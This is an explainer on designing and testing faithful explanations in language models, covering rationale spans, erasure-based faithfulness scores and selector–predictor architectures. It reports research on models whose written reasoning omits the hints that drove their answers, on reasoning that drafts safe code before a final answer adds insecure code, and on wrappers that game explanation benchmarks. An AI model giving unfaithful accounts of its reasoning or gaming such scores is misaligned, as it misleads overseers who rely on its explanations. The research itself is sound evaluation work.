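# Designing language models to produce checkable explanations: rationale spans, retrieved evidence, executable programs and proof traces

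## What makes an explanation checkable

A checkable explanation is a reason for a language model's answer that a person or a machine can test, and that could fail the test. Language models will produce a justification for almost anything on request. If a doctor asks a model why it suggested a diagnosis, it will return several fluent sentences. Those sentences may have nothing to do with how the model arrived at the diagnosis, and the doctor can't learn much about whether they do by reading them more closely.

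Researchers have responded by building systems whose explanations take a more definite form. Some select words from their input, called a rationale span, and answer from those words. Others fetch documents and cite them, write a program that a computer runs, or produce a proof that a small program checks step by step.

A check on an explanation must at least be able to refute it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about descriptions of models in ordinary language. The paper cites earlier work on explanation methods whose output stayed the same after researchers randomized the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Because such output would fit any model, it doesn't explain the particular model being studied.

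A small example shows what the four formats look like:

> Orders over $50 ship free to mainland addresses. Dana orders three shirts at $18 each, to a mainland address. Does she pay for shipping?

The shirts come to $54, so she does not. The explanation for "no" might be:

- a span: "Orders over $50 ship free", "three shirts at $18 each" and "to a mainland address", copied out of the question;
- a cited source: "No, orders over $50 ship free", with a link to that sentence in the shop's delivery terms;
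- a program: `pays = not (3 * 18 > 50 and mainland)`, which gives `False` when `mainland` is true;
- a proof: 3 × 18 = 54 and 54 > 50; the address is mainland; by the shop's rule, shipping is free.

These explanations show different parts of the work. The span doesn't show the multiplication, and the citation supports the claim about the shop's policy but not the price of Dana's order.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

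*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that are easy to confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. Later work has largely kept these definitions.

Mental arithmetic provides a clear example of an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined the internal computation of a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. Two paths ran in parallel, one estimating the sum roughly and the other calculating the last digit exactly, and they combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That description is highly plausible and correct as arithmetic, but it is unfaithful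 because the tracing showed a different procedure. A description of the two paths would have been more faithful but would have seemed stranger to most readers.

The gap can also be visible in a model's outputs. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a model asked to judge whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the two options were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws. Either explanation might seem acceptable on its own, but together they suggest that the model chose B because of its position, which neither explanation mentions.

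Asking readers whether an explanation seems right therefore does not test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the evaluation should not involve human judgement at all, since people who already understood the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive reason that played no part in the prediction. Such an explanation may be worse than none. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because any explanation is an approximation that loses information, so they recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

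The faithfulness of an explanation is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers therefore rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

### Explanations beside the answer and explanations in its path

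Many explanations are generated separately from the answer. A system might have one component that makes the decision and another that writes a reason for it, trained on reasons that people wrote. This training rewards text that resembles a human explanation, and nothing in the system requires that text to reflect how the decision was made.

The alternative is a bottleneck, in which the stage that gives the answer receives only the explanation. For Dana's order, a first stage might read the whole question and write "3 × 18 = 54; over 50; mainland; free over 50 to mainland". A second stage would then answer from that line, without access to the question.

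Probability notation makes the difference exact. Write *z* for the question, *x* for the explanation and *y* for the answer. An ordinary language model writes the explanation and then answers with both texts in view:

p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) · p(y | z, x)

In a bottleneck the question drops out of the last term:

p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) · p(y | x)

*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of faithful reasoning in which the question influences the answer only through the explanation. The paper explains that ordinary models do not meet this definition because the extra *z* in the first formula leaves a direct route from question to answer, which a model can take whatever its explanation contains.

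Restricting the second stage to the explanation alone creates another problem. Training data usually specifies the right answer but not the right explanation, since many explanations would do. A first stage trained to help the second stage succeed may therefore learn to write text that simply states the answer. For example, "Dana pays nothing" is enough for the second stage to answer correctly, but it contains no reasoning for a person to check.

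The implementation also affects how much information can bypass the explanation. CASE lets the model read the question while it writes its reasoning, then blocks the answer from drawing directly on the question's words. The model's internal states at each word of the reasoning still contain information about the question, which can reach the answer without appearing in the visible text. CASE is therefore a leaky bottleneck by the strict definition above. Wang and colleagues also tried deleting the question, and found that CASE did better on both accuracy and faithfulness.

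Even a tight bottleneck does not guarantee that the answering stage uses the explanation. It only prevents that stage from accessing the question. A second stage that always answers "no" satisfies the formula while ignoring the explanation. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, therefore treat the absence of a shortcut and the causal use of the reasoning as separate requirements, and note that a model can meet the first trivially when its outputs carry no information. As Jacovi and Goldberg advise, a designer's claim that a system is interpretable by construction needs the same tests as any other claim.

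### Three questions

Someone inspecting an explanation needs to ask three things about it.

1. Did the answer depend on the explanation?
2. Is the explanation valid by its own standard? A cited source has to support the sentence, a program has to run, a proof has to check.
3. Does the explanation address the question that the user asked?

The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no, as Dana's order shows. A model might answer "no" from habit, because shops in its training data often ship free, and then attach the correct sentence from the delivery terms. The citation is valid and relevant, but the answer did not depend on it. Another model might write "3 × 18 = 44, which is under 50" and conclude that Dana pays for shipping. Its answer depended on the explanation, which contains an arithmetic error. A program might also compare the price of one shirt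 with the threshold. The test `18 > 50` runs without error and the system faithfully reports the result, but it tells Dana that she owes shipping because the program tested the wrong quantity.

People most often confuse dependence with validity. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu that separates the two. Under this definition, a correct argument for the right answer is independent of how the model decided, so giving one does not make an explanation faithful. Conversely, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does not strictly require a faithful explanation to be sound, because a model can reason badly and an explanation can report that reasoning accurately.

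The questions also have to be answered in different ways. Validity is often the quickest to establish, since an interpreter or a proof checker can check it in moments. Dependence requires an experiment, commonly an erasure test, in which someone removes or alters what the explanation names and reruns the model. Judging fit with the user's question usually requires comparing a formal object with a sentence in ordinary language, and there is no general procedure for that.

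### Why written reasoning does not establish dependence

A language model's most familiar explanation is its chain of thought, the free-form reasoning it writes before an answer. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and estimated that 21.7% relied on it as a true account of the model's reasoning. Among the papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did.

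The ordinary model of the first formula can answer directly from the question even when it writes a chain of thought first, and the transcript does not show whether the answer depended on that chain. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) demonstrates this with small models trained on arithmetic modulo 97, in lines such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. One model might compute 96 from the middle expression, while another might print the same line but compute 96 from the opening expression and ignore the middle one. An experimenter can tell them apart only by replacing the 18 with another number and checking whether the result changes. In these experiments, it changed when the training data contained few errors. Once errors in the middle expressions passed a critical rate, the models learned to skip that step, and changing it barely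 affected the result.

Large models show similar behaviour when given a planted hint. In experiments that Barez and colleagues review, researchers added an answer to the prompt and asked for a justification. The models usually adopted the planted answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's justifications mentioned it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Barez and colleagues concede that hint tests can overstate the problem, because reasoning that omits the hint may still have contributed to the answer. Errors within the written reasoning are stronger evidence that it is incomplete. In one example from the same review, a model gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, to add up the sides without noting the change, so the 13 came from something outside the written steps.

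Answers can still depend on written reasoning, but how much they do varies with the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had solved correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, cut off the rest and made it continue. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, followed the corrupted step to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school maths and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems. It continued to the right answer without mentioning the error in 94.5% of cases on the maths and 37.4% on the hard problems. These silent-recovery rates change considerably with the instructions given to the model that classified the outcomes, but the wrong-answer rates do not. The maths problems also received a different kind of corruption from the others. However, when Jia and Mu corrupted numbers in harder arithmetic, the errors carried through 64.5% of the time,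 so difficulty seems to explain most of the difference.

At the far end of that range, models need the chain to solve the task. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, had models track four letters through a series of swaps between boxes, writing down the full arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one arrangement with a wrong one. Both versions of Qwen3-14B tested carried the wrong arrangement forward at least 97% of the time, compared with 16–18% for the smallest models in the family. Without written steps, every model capable of the task performed at chance on problems with four or more swaps, so the large models could hardly solve these problems without using what they had written.

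Both studies used models of at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a larger model may well do the steps these models had to write out without writing them down. Dana's question is also relatively easy. A capable model can multiply 3 by 18 without writing anything, so a chain of thought that reaches "no" is weak evidence that the chain produced that answer. Developers can make written reasoning more orderly by training it against a checker, but they still need to test whether the answer depends on it.

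In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) show what can go wrong when a reader trusts the code a model drafts in its chain of thought. They built a tool that explores a model's most probable responses to a prompt, runs each through an automatic checker, and computes provable upper and lower bounds on the probability that a response passes. They applied it to two reasoning models completing C and C++ code, under system prompts written to provoke insecure output. For each of ten prompts, they sampled 50 chains of thought, selected those whose drafted code passed a security checker, and bounded the probability that the final answer would contain insecure code. They certified an answer as risky if the lower bound was above 10%.

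| Model | Chains with safe drafted code | Followed by an answer certified risky |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 49 | 11 (22%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 164 | 80 (49%) |

Ten adversarial prompts are too few to yield a general rate, and the result varies by task. When the same models decided in their reasoning to refuse a request for toxic text, a risky answer followed only 5.8% and 3.0% of the time. In the code cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft was safe because it stopped just short of the dangerous line, which the final answer then added. The code figures therefore don't show that the models reversed a decision to write safe code. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would still have approved the draft, since the checker's verdict covered only that draft and the model didn't have to submit it as its answer.

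## Testing an explanation by erasing what it names

If an answer depended on certain words, deleting them should change the answer or at least lower the model's confidence in it. Most automatic tests of faithfulness are erasure tests built on this idea. Researchers developed them using highlighted words, which are easy to delete because they are already part of the input.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

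DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two scores that most later work uses. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets, including film reviews and reports of clinical trials, in which people have marked the words that justify each answer. Write *x* for the input, *r* for the rationale span and *x* \ *r* for the input without the span. Write *m* for the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted from the full input. Then:

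comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the span is erased, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the fall when only the span remains, so a low value is good, despite the name. Either score can be negative; negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without the words that supposedly led to its answer.

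Suppose a classifier answers "no" to the question of whether Dana pays for shipping. Its rationale is "Orders over $50 ship free", "three shirts at $18 each" and "to a mainland address", which together make up 14 of the question's 24 words. With invented numbers, the test might go like this:

| What the classifier reads | Confidence in "no" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| The whole question | 0.90 | |
| The question without the span | 0.50 | 0.40 (comprehensiveness) |
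| The span alone | 0.84 | 0.06 (sufficiency) |
| The question without 14 random words | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 14 random words alone | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Deleting 14 random words already produces a drop of 0.24, so only 0.16 of the 0.40 drop reflects which words the classifier chose. Keeping the span beats keeping random words by 0.26.

Many explanation methods give every word an importance score instead of choosing a span, so someone has to decide how many of the top words count as the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues either took as many words as people had marked on average in that dataset, or averaged over five cut-offs: the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If B is the set of cut-offs and r_k contains the tokens up to the k-th one, the averaged score is:

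averaged comprehensiveness = 1/(|B| + 1) · Σ [m(x) − m(x \ r_k)], for k from 0 to |B|

The term for k = 0, with nothing deleted, is zero. Averaged sufficiency works in the same way.

Later papers keep the names "sufficiency" and "comprehensiveness" but change the formulas, so readers have to check the definitions before comparing figures from two papers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* counts how often the predicted class changes or stays the same, so higher sufficiency is better. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), a good explanation has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness, the reverse of ERASER on both measures.

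### Comparing with random erasure

Real results show how much the random control matters. One of the ERASER datasets, e-SNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. DeYoung and colleagues tested a single classifier with several ways of scoring its words. Attention scores are the weights that the network gives to words as it combines them. LIME is a method that alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. These are the averaged scores:

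| Source of the word scores | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random, mean of 10 runs | 0.081 | 0.487 |

Deleting the words with the most attention lowers confidence barely more than deleting random ones, and keeping only those words preserves confidence less well than keeping a random selection. The 0.105 is therefore hardly evidence that attention is faithful, though without the bottom row it might look like weak evidence. LIME does much better than chance on comprehensiveness and modestly better on sufficiency, but it has some advantage in this test because it also finds important words by altering the input.

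The sufficiency figures are all high, partly because the inputs average only 16 tokens. The top 1% of an input is therefore less than one token, and the top 10% is one or two. A model given so little text can hardly keep its confidence, whichever words it gets.

The same experiments also show that one explanation can be more plausible than another but less faithful. On film reviews, the attention scores agreed more closely than LIME's with the words people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). But deleting the words LIME selected lowered the model's confidence by 0.187, compared with 0.129 for those selected by attention.

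### The damage that deletion does

Deleting the rationale from Dana's question leaves "to mainland addresses. Dana orders, . Does she pay for shipping?" Almost no training text looks like this, so a language model's confidence may fall because the text is broken, regardless of what the missing words said.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be in image classifiers. Their classifier labelled 76.68% of clean test photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour value. New classifiers trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information a classifier needs, and the original model failed mainly because the damaged photographs were unlike those it was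 trained on.

Hooker and colleagues proposed Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which makes retraining part of the test. The evaluator ranks the pixels of every training and test image by their supposed importance, replaces the top fraction, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues did this five times for each setting because results vary between training runs. If the explanation method has found the pixels that matter, accuracy should drop faster than it does when pixels are removed at random.

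They tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and used the worst possible ranking, which put those 4 last. Without retraining, accuracy fell soon after removal began, so a completely wrong ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. On photographs, the common explanation methods they tried did no better than a random ranking, and only certain ways of combining many noisy estimates beat it.

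ROAR's drawback is that it tests a different model from the one that needed explaining. Suppose the classifier in Dana's case relied on the word "free". A new model that never sees "free" in training may learn to rely on "over $50" and do just as well. ROAR would then rate "free" as unimportant, although the original answer depended on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant inputs, but argue that a sharp drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed inputs mattered to the original model. That seems right, but the result is hard to interpret when accuracy doesn't drop.

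Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, add that retraining takes a lot of computation and that the pattern of gaps can reveal the correct label to the new model. They instead prepare the model for text with gaps in advance, so the model they test is the one they would deploy. They use RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in masked words, and their procedure has three steps.

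1. They fine-tune the model on its task and leave half of each training batch intact. In each text of the other half they mask a random share of the tokens, anywhere from 0 to 100%.
2. They check that the test texts, masked according to the explanation, look familiar to the model. To do this they compare its internal activations on those texts with its activations on randomly masked ones, and a statistical test flags any that fall outside the usual range.
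3. They mask the most important tokens, say the top 10%, recompute the importance of the rest, mask another 10%, and continue until nothing is left. The explanation counts as faithful if performance falls below the level that random masking produces.

The recomputation in the third step accounts for redundant words. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", the second word may matter only after the first is erased.

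Masked fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on any of the 16 datasets, although the models needed somewhat longer training. It also revealed clear differences between explanation methods. On short film-review sentences, the area between the random curve and the explanation's curve was 51.6% for a method that leaves out one word at a time. It was 12.2% for a standard method based on gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to small changes in each word. One variant of the gradient method scored −3.7%, slightly worse than chance.

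The second step can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that inputs are familiar. The method also requires control over training and a model that can handle masked inputs. Most current chat models generate text from left to right and have no mask token, and Madsen and colleagues leave extending the method to them for future work. They suggest that it may be enough to tell an instruction-following model that parts of the text are redacted.

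Another way around the problem is to construct cases in which the experimenter already knows what the model used. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, gave models passages that contradicted what they had learned in training. One passage placed the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have taken it from the passage, so a good explanation should highlight the passage, and in particular that word. Attention and a widely used gradient method did poorly at this in most settings, and all the methods became less accurate as the passages grew longer. Success on constructed cases may not carry over to ordinary questions, because faithfulness varies with the model and the task, as Madsen and colleagues point out.

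### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

When a score is easy to compute, people can optimize for it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that the ERASER scores can be gamed this way. Their method relies on the fact that a text with words removed is easy to tell from a complete one.

They trained a small classifier, the case detector, to recognize whether an input was a complete text, an explanation by itself, or a text with its explanation removed. In the last two cases, it also had to predict which label the explanation was for. They then wrapped the detector around an existing model. For a complete text, the wrapper returns the original model's answer. For an explanation alone, it returns 100% confidence in the label the detector predicts, and for a text without its explanation, it returns 0% confidence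 in that label.

On film reviews with attention-based explanations, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for complete reviews. The original model's confidence still averaged 77.7% after the highlighted words were removed, so the wrapper had a lot of room to lower it.

Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so that higher is better:

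reversed sufficiency = m(r) − m(x)

Adding this to comprehensiveness cancels m(x) and leaves m(r) − m(x \ r), which can't exceed 1. The wrapper raised this sum from 0.07 to 0.80 for attention, and to 0.77 even for randomly chosen words. LIME without the wrapper reached only 0.37. Hsia and colleagues also inflated EVAL-X, a score designed to detect spans that merely encode the answer.

Few developers would build such a wrapper in good faith, but a model trained to score well could learn similar behaviour. The scores depend on how the model treats fragments, and the formulas don't link this to how it treats complete texts. A random-erasure control would expose the wrapper only if the detector reacted to random erasures in the same way. Masked fine-tuning wouldn't rule it out either, since masks are easy to recognize. The scores are therefore more trustworthy for testing a model that nobody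 has optimized for them than for training one.

### The scores on current language models

A classifier gives a probability for each label, but a language model that writes free text has no single number to track. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) compare the model's probabilities for every possible next word before and after erasure. *Sentence-Level Attribution* has the model write a new text from the altered input, then uses a second model to judge whether that text still supports the original sentence. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model can give different outputs for identical inputs, so one changed answer after one deletion proves little and the test needs to be repeated. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies the averaged ERASER scores to language models with some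 of their attention layers removed. It repeats every experiment with three random seeds because explanation methods can also vary between runs.

The amount of text erased can distort a comparison between explanation methods. In the tests that Huang and Chan examine, each word stays in the input with a probability equal to its importance score. Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. Both rank the words identically, but the first keeps 60% of them on average and the second 42%, so the first may look better at preserving the answer merely because it keeps more text. Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to whatever power gives all the methods the same average score. Each score in the second set is the square of the matching score in the first, so the correction makes the two sets identical.

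The result can also depend on how the text is erased. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters and compared the tokens highlighted by each explanation with 50 random token sets of the same size. They kept the tokens in each set and either deleted the others or replaced them with words from other examples. Their win rate is the share of random sets that preserve the prediction less well than the explanation does. For attention scores from Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, it was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, so the same explanation looks faithful under one test and worse than chance under the other. For Qwen 2.5 on the same data, the two win rates were nearly identical, at 77.3% and 77.5%.

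On long film reviews, however, most models had higher win rates when words were replaced rather than deleted, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review does more damage than replacing that much of it with unrelated words. Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method did worse than random. Most of these used gradients, which often picked out words such as "a" at the start of a sentence and missed words such as "gorgeous".

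Basu and Chakraborty also applied the comparison to the reasoning steps of ten larger models, in 120 set-ups. They counted an ERASER-style comprehensiveness score above 0.5 as a pass, and also a win rate above 55% against random steps. The two tests of comprehensiveness gave different results in 53 set-ups, and in 49 of these the raw score passed but the win rate did not. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense questions, the raw score was 0.95 but the win rate was 19%. Removing almost anything from the reasoning spoiled the output. Ties count as losses, so such a low win rate may mean that the explanation is no better than random steps, rather than worse.

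An explanation can have good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness when the cited words are enough to produce the answer but the model can also reach it in other ways. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, found this pattern when they asked Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B to label a text, quote their evidence from it and explain the decision. They varied only the language of the explanation. In this study, comprehensiveness is the share of answers that change when the evidence is removed, and sufficiency is the share that stay the same when only the evidence remains, so high values are good for both.

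When the models explained Hindi texts in English instead of Hindi, comprehensiveness was lower and sufficiency higher. The same was true for Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, on all three tasks and with both models, 24 comparisons in total. The change was largest when Qwen fact-checked Hindi texts. Switching to English explanations lowered comprehensiveness from 0.579 to 0.101 and raised sufficiency from 0.334 to 0.612, while accuracy hardly changed. With English explanations, the quoted evidence alone reproduced the answer 61% of the time, but removing it changed the answer only 10% of the time.

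In one of their examples, a Hindi text says that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella and left the house, and the model has to judge whether she used an umbrella because of the rain. When the model explained its answer in Hindi, it quoted the phrases about the rain and the umbrella, and masking both changed the answer. When it explained in English, it quoted only the rain phrase. Masking that phrase did not change the answer, probably because the umbrella phrase was still there and was enough to support it.

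Differences in quotation length can't easily explain the overall pattern, because shorter quotations would lower comprehensiveness but should lower sufficiency as well. A more serious worry is that the model gives a default label whenever it sees masked text, regardless of which words are missing. The two rates would then add up to exactly 1, and on the third task, detecting hate speech, they add up to between 0.90 and 1.00 in every setting. Masking the same number of random words would help to separate the two explanations.

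A similar gap arises when language models can rely on memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution* reports that removing the source sentences had a limited effect for every explanation method tested, because the models could write plausible text from what they had learned in training. Low comprehensiveness therefore doesn't show that an explanation picked the wrong sentences, since the model may not have needed any sentence in the input.

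Sufficiency scores are also ambiguous. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) gave four small language models only the words that people had marked as important, and compared the results with those for the full text. In one film-review sentence, the words "the greatest family-oriented" alone gave a higher probability of "positive" than the whole sentence did. Removing the surrounding text lowered BERT's confidence on average across the tasks but tended to raise ModernBERT's, although the marked words were the same. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score measures the influence of the surrounding text more than the quality of the rationale, and propose calling it "contextual impact".

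The researchers had also expected models to do best on texts where the marked words were enough. Instead, most of the models were more often correct on texts where removing the context lowered their confidence the most. This may be partly because the researchers tracked the probability of the correct label, which starts high when the model is right and so can fall further.

### A recipe for any format

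The same four-step test works for explanations that aren't part of the input, but each kind requires erasing a different unit.

1. Name the unit. This is the smallest piece of the explanation that someone could change by itself, such as a span, a cited document, a line of a program or a premise of a proof.
2. Remove or alter it. An alteration is often better because it leaves no hole and predicts a particular result. If Dana orders two shirts instead of three, the total is $36, and a model that used the number should now say that she pays for shipping.
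3. Rerun everything that comes after the unit, and keep everything before it fixed. If later reasoning stays in place, the model can copy the old result from there, which is why Jia and Mu cut it off. If the model may choose a new span or fetch another document, the test measures how well it recovers, and says little about whether the first answer depended on the original evidence.
4. Subtract a control. The experimenter makes a comparable change to something that the explanation doesn't name, and repeats both versions if the model's outputs vary.

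The result is a difference between two effects:

dependence = change after altering the named unit − average change after altering comparable units that the explanation does not name

For Dana's order, changing her name is a suitable control. If the answer changes in 18 of 20 runs with a new number of shirts and in 1 of 20 with a new name, the dependence is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85.

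## Models that answer only from selected spans

An erasure test can show that a model ignored the words offered as its reason, but it doesn't change the model. A designer can instead let the answering stage see only those words. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) pioneered this design for neural text models. Much of the later work on rationale spans aims to make such models easier to train or to reduce the loss of accuracy.

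### The selector and the predictor

The model consists of two neural networks, a selector and a predictor. The selector reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of being kept. It then samples a mask from these probabilities, with 1 for each word to keep and 0 for each word to drop. The predictor receives only the kept words.

Lei and colleagues tested the design on beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. The training data contained the ratings but didn't mark the words that supported them, so the selector had to learn which words mattered from how well the predictor could predict the ratings using only the selected words. For a five-star appearance rating, a good selection might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

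Write *x* for the text, *y* for the correct answer and *s* for the mask, with s_t as its value for word *t*. Write *r* for the kept words. The cost of one mask is:

cost(s, x, y) = ‖pred(r) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ s_t + λ₂ Σ |s_t − s_(t−1)|

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second counts the kept words, and the third counts the switches between keeping and dropping, which favours phrases over scattered words. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. Without them, the selector could simply keep the entire text. Training adjusts both networks together to minimize the expected cost over the masks that the selector might sample:

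minimize Σ over (x, y) of E[cost(s, x, y)], with s drawn from the selector's distribution p(s | x)

The span used so far in Dana's question keeps 14 words. The phrases about the shirts and the address are next to each other, so the words form two unbroken runs and the mask switches three times. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ for the beer reviews, which would make the penalty here 14λ₁ + 3 × 2λ₁ = 20λ₁. Keeping only "$50", "free", "three", "$18" and "mainland" would give a penalty of 5λ₁ + 10 × 2λ₁ = 25λ₁. The longer selection therefore has the lower penalty, and it is also the one a person can read.

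Lei and colleagues checked the selections against about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked the aspect that each sentence discussed. For appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences marked as discussing it, compared with 80.6% of the words that an attention-based model weighted most heavily. The figures were 95.1% and 88.4% for smell, and 80.2% and 65.3% for palate. The selector kept 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for each of the other two aspects.

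These figures measure agreement with people, so they are evidence of plausibility. The measure is lenient because any word in the right sentence counts. The training data also helped. People who like how a beer tastes tend to like how it smells, so a selector could predict the smell rating from praise for the taste. Lei and colleagues avoided much of this by training on reviews whose ratings differed more from one aspect to another. Training on an ordinary collection of reviews would do less to steer the selector toward the right sentences.

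### Why the selector is hard to train

Neural networks learn from gradients, which show how a small change in each internal setting would affect the cost. A sampled mask provides no such gradient, because its values jump between 0 and 1. Computing the expected cost exactly would avoid sampling, but a text of *n* words has 2ⁿ possible masks, which already comes to 16.8 million for the 24 words of Dana's question. Lei and colleagues instead sample a few masks for each text and estimate the selector's gradient with a formula from reinforcement learning, known as REINFORCE:

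∇E[cost] = E[cost(s, x, y) · ∇ log p(s | x)]

The resulting updates make masks with lower loss more likely relative to those with higher loss. However, each mask has a single loss, which doesn't show which of its words helped. If a mask contains "free" along with six useless words, the update treats all seven alike. The predictor also changes during training, so a mask that works badly now might have worked well later.

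In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) measured the instability by training this design five times on sentences from film reviews, changing only the random seed. Its F1 score, a measure of classification performance where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. They also found that the selector tended to end up keeping the whole text or none of it.

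Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, made the mask differentiable. For each word, their selector outputs two numbers that define a distribution between 0 and 1. The model draws a value, rescales it to a range from slightly below 0 to slightly above 1, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Many values are therefore exactly 0 or 1, and the rest vary smoothly with the selector's outputs and provide a gradient. The expected number of kept words also has an exact formula, so the designer can choose a target share of the text to keep and let training adjust the penalties to reach it.

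On the beer reviews, this raised precision for palate to 89.8%, from 80.5% in their own version of Lei and colleagues' model, with both models keeping 7% of the words. A word can still receive a value such as 0.4 and reach the predictor at reduced strength, and a plain highlight wouldn't distinguish it from a word passed at full strength. Jain and colleagues compared the method with Lei and colleagues' on four datasets using BERT, and it did worse on all four. They suggest that setting word vectors to zero may interfere with training networks like BERT.

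### FRESH: score, cut and retrain

Jain and colleagues propose avoiding joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH, has three steps.

1. Train a support model on the full texts, then use its attention weights or gradients to score every word.
2. Keep a fixed share of each text, either the highest-scoring individual words or the unbroken stretch with the highest total score. A separate extractor can also learn to make this selection.
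3. Train a separate predictor on the resulting snippets, and show it only snippets when it is in use.

The scores in the first step don't have to be faithful to the support model. Attention was barely better than chance as an explanation of a finished classifier in the e-SNLI tests above, but FRESH uses it only to choose words for the snippet. Poor choices make the predictor less accurate, but the snippet is still the predictor's only input text.

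Jain and colleagues tested FRESH on five datasets: film-review sentences (SST), news articles sorted by topic (AG News), abstracts of clinical trials (Evidence Inference), full film reviews (Movies), and proposed answers to questions about a passage (MultiRC). The table gives F1 scores for the best variant of each method.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Share kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues' design |
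|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 17 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| AG News | 30 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Evidence Inference | 349 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Movies | 728 | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| MultiRC | 297 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The drop in performance depends heavily on how much text is left. A snippet from a full film review has more than 200 words, so a drop of only 0.01 isn't surprising, whereas a snippet from an SST sentence has three or four words. The scoring method also matters. On SST, FRESH reached 0.81 with attention but at most 0.70 with gradients, which is lower than the older design's score.

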